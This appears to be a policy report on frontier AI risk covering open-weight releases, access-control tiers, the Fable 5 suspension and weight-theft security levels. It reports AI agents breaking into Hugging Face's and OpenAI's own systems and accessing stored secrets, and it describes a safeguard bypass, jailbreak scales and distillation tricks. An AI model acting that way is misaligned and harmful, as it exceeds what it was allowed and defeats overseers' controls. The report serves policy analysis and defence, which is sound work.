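The marginal risk of releasing a model is how much more harm to expect if the developer releases it than if it does not, given what people can already obtain. SB 53's exclusion for readily available information rests on a similar idea.

Researchers can measure part of this difference by giving one group a model and another group only the existing alternative. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus; one group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would imply that about 54% of the model group did. Writing a feasible protocol does not show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory.

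How much danger publishing a model adds depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model slightly better than the best open one. The new model may add a great deal of danger compared with the internet alone, but it adds little compared with the existing open model, which criminals would use if they couldn't get the new one. The company can reasonably argue that withholding its model would achieve almost nothing. By the same reasoning, though, publishing it would bring legitimate users only a small benefit.

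Small increases in capability from one open model to the next can still add up to a large one. AISI and CAISI test models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later, and the best American models averaged 28.5. If each later open model got three steps further than the last, five releases would cover the whole attack, and each developer could say that its own model had added little.

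An average can also understate how much a small improvement matters. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI took this as evidence that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

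### How far open models trail

When a model is well ahead of every open one, the marginal risk of releasing its weights depends partly on how soon another developer will publish an equally capable model. If that will happen in five months, releasing the weights today brings the danger forward by five months. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months. The gap was eight points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

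AISI looked only at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. To measure a model's lag, it found the hosted model with a similar success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

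| Who measured it | Date of result | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
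| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again, because the two groups use different tests. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, such as biology. It also says they do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

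During the lag, defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. Some repairs also create a danger, because attackers can use a published fix to build an exploit before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits in that window, for roughly $1,000 each.

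### The case for open weights

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back. This worries critics, but supporters value it because an organisation that builds on a hosted model depends on a provider that can raise the price, change the model or discontinue it. A hospital can also run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, and a small firm can adapt it to an unusual task.

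On AISI's simulated attack, a long run cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices are part of the argument for competition because they help legitimate users and leave them less dependent on a few firms, but they also make repeated attempts cheaper for attackers.

Independent researchers who study how a model works internally also need its weights, because they cannot do this work through a chat window. AISI says some of its safety research depends on access to weights. A company could give approved researchers access to its private model, but it would then decide who studies it and could turn away its critics.

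Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Someone investigating an attack often has to ask a model the same questions as the attacker, and a hosted model's filters may block both. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Nicolas Papernot led a University of Toronto study showing that freely available models could power self-spreading malware in an isolated laboratory. He wants the response to include more open models of all sizes.

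Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's argument overstated. He points out in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He would keep dangerous capabilities out of open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August 2026 about open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available. OpenAI sells hosted models that compete with open ones, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

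The defence argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. Finding a software flaw is the first step towards repairing it, and programmers do this work every day. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix. A policy could therefore set a looser limit on open models' hacking skill than on their knowledge of dangerous biology. Most open models are not dangerously capable in either area, and withholding the few that are would not remove the benefits of the rest.

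### How current laws treat open-weight models

California's SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor adds duties for them. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. The developer of an open-weight frontier model must therefore publish the same report as the developer of a hosted one. The New York and Illinois laws largely follow SB 53.

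The compute threshold excludes many of the leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about 6% of the American threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, and xAI's hosted Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations. The American threshold would therefore cover Grok 4 but miss a similarly capable model that anyone can download. It would also miss OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10^24 operations.

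The EU's AI Act usually requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts open-source models from both duties if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Licences that forbid commercial use, for example, do not qualify under the European Commission's guidelines.

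An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and the provider then has all the heavier duties. Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's compute threshold too, at 58% of it, so those duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model. One criterion for designation is the number of registered users, which is a poor measure of how widely a model is used when people can download and run it without registering.

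The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models does not cover open models.

### Availability and safeguards as triggers

A legislature could require developers to meet extra duties before releasing a model's weights if testing shows that the model has dangerous capabilities. Publishing a harmless model would remain simple. The rule would be predictable because developers know in advance whether they plan to release the weights. It would also apply before release, which nobody can reverse.

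Such a rule would favor hosted models, and the largest companies sell most of those. It would also achieve little if a foreign developer released an equally capable model anyway. A legislature could reduce both problems by exempting any model no more capable than the open models already available. It could update that comparison only once a year, so that each new release did not immediately raise the limit for the next.

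Weak safeguards are more useful as a second test, applied once a model has shown a dangerous ability, than as a trigger on their own, because a harmless model does not need strong safeguards. A law could require safeguards to stop attackers with a stated level of skill and time from getting harmful help. Regulators would have to update that standard as attacks improve, and test each kind of misuse separately. For an open-weight model, they would have to test the version that a skilled user could make after removing the safeguards.

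In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) propose risk criteria based on a system's autonomy, its access to tools and the setting in which people use it. These criteria would cover an agent built on a small open model. Reporting duties would then have to apply to the companies that deploy such agents, because the original developer may never learn what the agents do.

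The developer of an open-weight model can do most of its safety work before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes this approach in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Keyword lists and a trained classifier filtered out text related to biological threats, removing about 8 to 9% of the data. The filtered models did just as well on standard tasks, according to the University of Oxford (2025), and further training did not readily restore the missing knowledge. Earlier methods, which trained a finished model to refuse, had failed after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining.

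In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked selectively in open models of proteins, but that its effects did not necessarily survive further training. A filtered model may also be able to use dangerous material that a user gives it. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that writes good software has to learn a lot about how software fails.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai worked with selected security partners during the delay, then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model 11 days before the planned release of its weights, and AISI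 and CAISI published their joint assessment in between. Two weeks is enough to test a model and repair some flaws, but it is short compared with the months defenders gain from the lag between hosted and open models.

A law that required developers to monitor the use of models above a certain capability, or to be able to withdraw them, would in effect ban the open release of those models. A legislature that wants such a ban should state it explicitly and say which capabilities justify it.

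## Who may use a capable model: access controls

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it and give some users more of its abilities than others. Access controls are the rules and checks that govern those choices, such as a rule that lets a bank's security team use a version of the flaw-finding model that will write exploits. They are distinct from safeguards, such as the model refusing to write an exploit, and from model security, which includes stopping a thief from copying the weights.

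These measures overlap in practice, because developers usually make a dangerous capability available by loosening the safeguards for approved users. Someone has to check those users before the conversation starts, since anyone can tell the model that they have permission to test a network. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, reports that the model accepts such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5.

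### From internal use to free download

At the most restrictive level, only the developer's staff use the model. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and extra monitoring while developing GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These limits guard against the model's own actions as well as careless or dishonest employees. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such models must also pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether they act as intended, before staff use them.

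A developer can then give access to a few outside testers it chooses. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June the programme had roughly 200 member organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

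Vetted professionals apply for access and explain their intended use. Daybreak Red, the upper level of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work, is open only to approved organisations and covers tasks such as writing exploits and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI requires separate approval for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and programs can call that model only from approved network addresses.

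Daybreak Blue, the lower level, is also open to individual customers who verify their identity. They must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into a product. Approval doesn't change the model's behaviour until someone switches Daybreak on.

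Members of the public need only an ordinary account, so the provider relies mainly on safeguards and monitoring. It can still treat users differently without an application process. For example, Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Once people can download the weights, the developer can no longer apply these checks. A company that rents out processors could still ask customers who they are and what they plan to run. That might stop a criminal who needs hundreds of processors, but not someone running a small model on their own computer. Cloud companies also sell access to models they host, so a developer's rules have to apply to those sales too.

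### Logs, monitoring and revocation

An attacker can split a task into many requests that each look harmless, and a provider that deletes each conversation immediately may never see the pattern. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required all traffic on Fable, Mythos and similarly capable models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It records each time a person looks at the data, and says it does not train models on it.

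Business customers objected to the data storage. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a replacement that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, where automated monitoring can still run. By default, the customer does any human review. Customer review should work well against a stolen account or a rogue employee but may work less well if the customer is the attacker, which makes the initial vetting of customers more important.

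Revocation can also go wrong. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user with approved access described losing it overnight in August. He saw only a message that the website could not verify his identity or that his account was ineligible. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a security team that loses a tool it depends on needs to know why and how to appeal.

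### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

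The public version therefore contains all the dangerous abilities, and the classifiers have to block their use. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported that outside hackers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

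Anthropic has since changed what separates the two versions. Fable 5.1, released in September, will look for software flaws for any user, but it still passes requests for exploits to the Opus models. Mythos 5.1 has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Scientists in the life science programme get more help with biology while the hacking safeguards stay on, which makes sense because a virologist doesn't need to write exploits.

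At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains.

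A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built another from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two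 flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. It judged its safeguards sufficient, citing its own jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That reduced failures to refuse by about four-fifths, before counting OpenAI's other filters. Attackers will, however, try things that OpenAI's testers did not.

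The restriction applies to the version of Astra that refuses less. OpenAI planned to give it first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. Its later help page still reserves that version for Daybreak Red:

| Model | General public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
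| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Safeguards can hinder ordinary users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

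Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

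The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it. If these results are right, the added risk was small. However, most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the model available again.

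An official could reasonably reply that the first known bypass is rarely the last, and that a government cannot wait for a worse one when hundreds of millions of people have access. That would justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the details out of the letter. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the bypass and a report that it believed had prompted the order, but said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

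Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more ordinary programming. It promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards as well. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
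- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, but it might score high for ease of use because it consisted largely of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials would also have to agree how much each criterion counts before such a scale could help them decide when to act.

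The order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that companies might also have to track indirect use. For example, a German engineer in Texas might use his employer's programming tool without knowing that it sends some requests to Fable 5. The employer might need to block those requests even though the engineer never opened an Anthropic account.

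### What the law requires

The tiered state laws do not require a developer to vet its users. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires a large developer to follow the risk plan it publishes. A developer that promises in its plan to restrict a capability to vetted users is legally bound to do so, but it can leave the promise out or revise the plan later.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for them to define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, but lets them choose their individual customers. Pending bills in Congress would add emergency powers over dangerous models.

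Access controls therefore remain largely voluntary, apart from orders such as the one in June. They are also common. METR compared 12 companies' safety policies in December 2025 and found that all included measures to prevent misuse of a released model, a category that includes access limits.

### A hospital that cannot get vetted

Suppose two people look after a small hospital's network. They can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in its software, and the public version of Astra to review and repair code. Either of them could apply for Daybreak Blue. But to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw, they need Daybreak Red, which does not take individual applications.

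The hospital itself can apply, but one factor OpenAI considers is how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which a large security company will find easier to show. OpenAI's contract for trusted access may also deter the hospital. A customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to non-profits and critical infrastructure, but guarantees neither money nor access.

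The hospital could hire a security firm that already has access. Daybreak's rules let the firm test the hospital's systems with permission, but not share its access with the hospital. This is probably the best option for now, though it costs money and may be slow during an attack.

Looser vetting would help the hospital but would also give more criminals access. Suppose 1,000 teams apply for a model that writes exploits, and 10 of them are criminals. Strict checks stop nine of the criminals but also reject 300 honest teams that lack the right paperwork. The checks are worthwhile only if one criminal with the model would do more harm than about 33 honest teams would prevent (300 ÷ 9). That seems likely for help with dangerous pathogens, but not for finding flaws in a hospital's own website.

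### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can pass every identity check, ask a model millions of ordinary questions and use the answers to train a rival model (distillation) without any of the original's safeguards. The provider also has a commercial reason to prevent this, so its safety claims deserve some scrutiny.

Rate limits alone do little. If the rival needs 5 million answers and the provider allows each account 5,000 a day, one account would take 1,000 days, but 1,000 accounts would take a single day. Anthropic reports that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make these accounts harder to obtain and help the provider recognise that they belong to the same customer.

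Anthropic also sends requests that show suspicious patterns to a weaker model. Distillers had extracted the model's reasoning by rewriting the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked this method for new customers who connect through their own software. These measures can slow copying, but a patient distiller can imitate an honest customer, who may also need millions of answers.

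### When open models catch up

Restricting access to a model's hacking capabilities helps defenders only until open models catch up, and defenders must wait for approval during part of that time. If open models take four months to catch up and vetting takes six weeks, an applicant loses about a third of those four months before starting work.

Once an open model has a skill, restricting that skill in other models mainly burdens people who obey the rules. In September, about 12 weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic began allowing Fable users to find software flaws with the model, but still let only vetted users write exploits. A regulator could require similar reviews of access limits at fixed intervals. Each review would have to compare the exact skill being restricted, since an open model that finds simple flaws may still be unable to attack a well-defended network.

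### Who should decide

Developers make most decisions about who may use a capable model today. They know their models best and can suspend a suspicious account within minutes. But they could also favour large customers or exclude rivals and critics. The published rules of OpenAI's programme provide no outside appeal for applicants who fail its checks.

A government may know about threats that a company does not, and it answers to voters. But it also puts its own country first. When US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait, although some also protect infrastructure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticised the US for having no set process for approving models. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that a bipartisan group in the House had asked for the order's legal basis. Anthropic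 wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

Some critics object to restricting access, no matter who decides. They argue that a few companies would choose a few hundred organisations to use the best tools, and everybody else would have to defend themselves with worse ones. The chosen organisations would also gain an advantage in research and business unrelated to safety. Supporters can answer that many of Glasswing's members maintain software that everyone uses, so a small hospital benefits when a browser maker repairs a flaw. But repairs to shared software don't correct mistakes in the hospital's own network.

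An independent body could publish the criteria for access, hear appeals and check that a developer does not deny competitors access. It would need technical staff and access to unreleased models, and it would have to make decisions before open models catch up.

### A proposal for three tiers of access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want national AI safety institutes to run such a system, with an international body to set common standards. They propose three tiers:

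- AI for Learning would consist of models with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone could use anonymously or download.
- AI for Exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as the models become more capable.
- Frontier AI would go only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. The provider would keep logs and could withdraw access, and nobody could download the weights.

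A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest score would decide the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

For example, an agent with modest abilities might score 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy if it could act for long periods without supervision. The autonomy score would put it in the top tier. This rule prevents a developer from offsetting a serious danger with low scores elsewhere.

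The rule can also produce odd results. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation in the top tier. On a plain reading, an airline that wanted a small model to sort its maintenance reports would need vetting and could not download the model, however weak it was. Their top tier also covers models "at or near the frontier". If that frontier moves, older models will drop into a lower tier even if they can still help someone build a weapon. If it stays fixed, the strictest controls will eventually cover models that are already widely available.

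Toh and Jain have not tested the scheme on real applicants, and they give no numerical limits for the tiers. They acknowledge that it would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that model weights leak, and that developers in some countries will publish their weights regardless. They expect the scheme to make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive only if regulators in different countries cooperate.

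## How model weights are protected from theft

Access controls work only while users have to go through the provider's servers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without an account, so the provider can't ban them or read their requests. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as people do with open-weight models.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a processor's memory, points out that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost.

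Thieves might also want a model's design or training data. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes and few people need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorize the main ideas of a design.

Model weights are large files, so limiting the speed of outgoing data can make them slow to steal. A thief with a connection of one gigabyte a second could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, and someone might notice. The slower connection could still carry around 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and badly hinder legitimate work.

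As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. A thief might exploit a software flaw, steal a password or find a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. Thieves might also bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired, tamper with a supplier's equipment or break into the building. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the surrounding software run hostile code. Others are cheap, since a $180 USB cable can give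 an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, good passwords won't stop a bribed employee. RAND therefore asked experts which attacks were feasible for each of five classes of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

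| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that hinders copying, joint approval of sensitive actions, elite outside testers, two independent layers of defence |
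| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights even while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No network connection to the outside world except for production use, supervision of everyone with access, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

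At SL2, an engineer bribed by a foreign government may be able to copy the weights to another machine, and the company might discover it only by reading the logs afterwards. At SL3, he can use the model through software that doesn't release the weights, and a colleague has to approve any further access. A government that also knows of a flaw in that software that the company hasn't found might still get the weights. SL4 therefore puts the output limit in hardware, which is harder to alter remotely. At SL5, the weights are stored on a network with no outside connection, and guards inspect the devices people bring in and out.

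SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. The most capable states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they give only a handful of targets top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

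RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a certificate. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

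### Work on the scheme since 2024

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, governments and data centres. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Under the draft, a developer would keep weights in "enclaves", each inside one building, on a network with no external connection. Only tested and signed code could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who had defeated the other defences.

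The draft starts with buildings and hardware because they take years to prepare. Today's AI processors are not ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs are not meant to stop physical attacks on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private employers can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

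Other researchers have extended the scheme beyond theft. *AI Integrity* (2026) addresses tampering, such as hidden instructions that make a model secretly loyal to someone. It proposes voluntary federal standards that would cover RAND's third class of attacker first and the most capable states last, once the technology exists. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same method to the research ideas behind models, with 44 kinds of attack and another five levels. These ideas are harder to contain than weights because a person can pass some of them on in a short conversation, but a thief who gets only the ideas still has to pay for a training run.

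### What developers say about their own security

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached the company's threshold for biological danger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' safety policies, cites the documents that accompanied those models and reports that the companies had put matching security measures in place. The template sets security level 3 (SL3) as the goal for a model at that threshold.

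According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to secure weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, while others have made no public security commitment. Nobody had yet developed the measures for SL4 and above, according to METR's template.

A promise to reach a security level is much weaker evidence than a successful test. The levels developers have reached are "not publicly stated anywhere", according to *Security*, a talk published by Far.ai, and outsiders have to estimate them. The speaker said some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. This practice would fall short even of SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

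Developers have a decent reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed public account of a company's defences would help thieves. But a company could let independent testers try to steal its weights, then publish the security level it passed and keep the details confidential.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was also an unplanned test of OpenAI's defences. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, usually meaning passwords and access keys. RAND lists stolen credentials among the main routes to weights, so the breach is a reason to doubt security claims that no outsider has checked, though it does not show that the agents could have taken any weights.

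### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against unauthorised access, release and theft, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, gives developers a detailed way to comply. A developer that signs the code has to:

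- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and set alerts for copying to devices it does not manage
- limit who can reach the weights and check the backgrounds of people who might
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It also writes its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop and must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. The code does not set a RAND level as the minimum, but the signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office how far its measures align with standards such as RAND's. It needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, which it initially judges for itself. If someone steals the weights, the signatory must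 normally report the breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk plan that describes how they secure unreleased weights, and to follow that plan. The New York and Illinois laws largely copy these requirements. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security.

Suppose a company lets 200 researchers keep weights on their laptops. On a plain reading, it could satisfy the Californian duty by describing that practice accurately. The description would embarrass the company and, if candid and specific, let journalists and customers see the problem. In Europe, the company would need to register and encrypt every copy, restrict access to those who need it, and convince the AI Office that the arrangement met its Security Goal. The European rules therefore give it a much stronger reason to take the weights off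 the laptops.

### Models that are worse than an open one

Guarding a model achieves little once anyone can download a better one. The European code therefore drops its security measures for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. METR's template adapts the rule, requiring strong protection for any model that matches or exceeds every open-weight model. A model that only equals the best open one stays protected. (The template's summary has looser wording which, read literally, would cover any model at least as good as the weakest open one.)

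xAI's hosted Grok 4 makes a good test case, because the open-weight Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later and scored one point higher on Epoch AI's index. If that index decided the matter, xAI could then have stopped protecting Grok 4's weights.

That would be a mistake if Grok 4 were better at one dangerous task. For example, if Grok 4 gave better help with pathogens, a thief who wanted a biological weapon would still gain from stealing it, even if Kimi K2.5 were better at programming. A one-point difference may also be noise. A safer rule would compare the models separately on each dangerous skill, with their safeguards removed, and require the open model to be clearly ahead.

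The exemption may not save much, because developers often keep old and new models on the same systems and have to protect the new ones anyway. RAND notes that the structure of the weights can reveal a model's design, so someone who stole an old model's weights might also learn something about the company's methods.

### Four ways to enforce security standards

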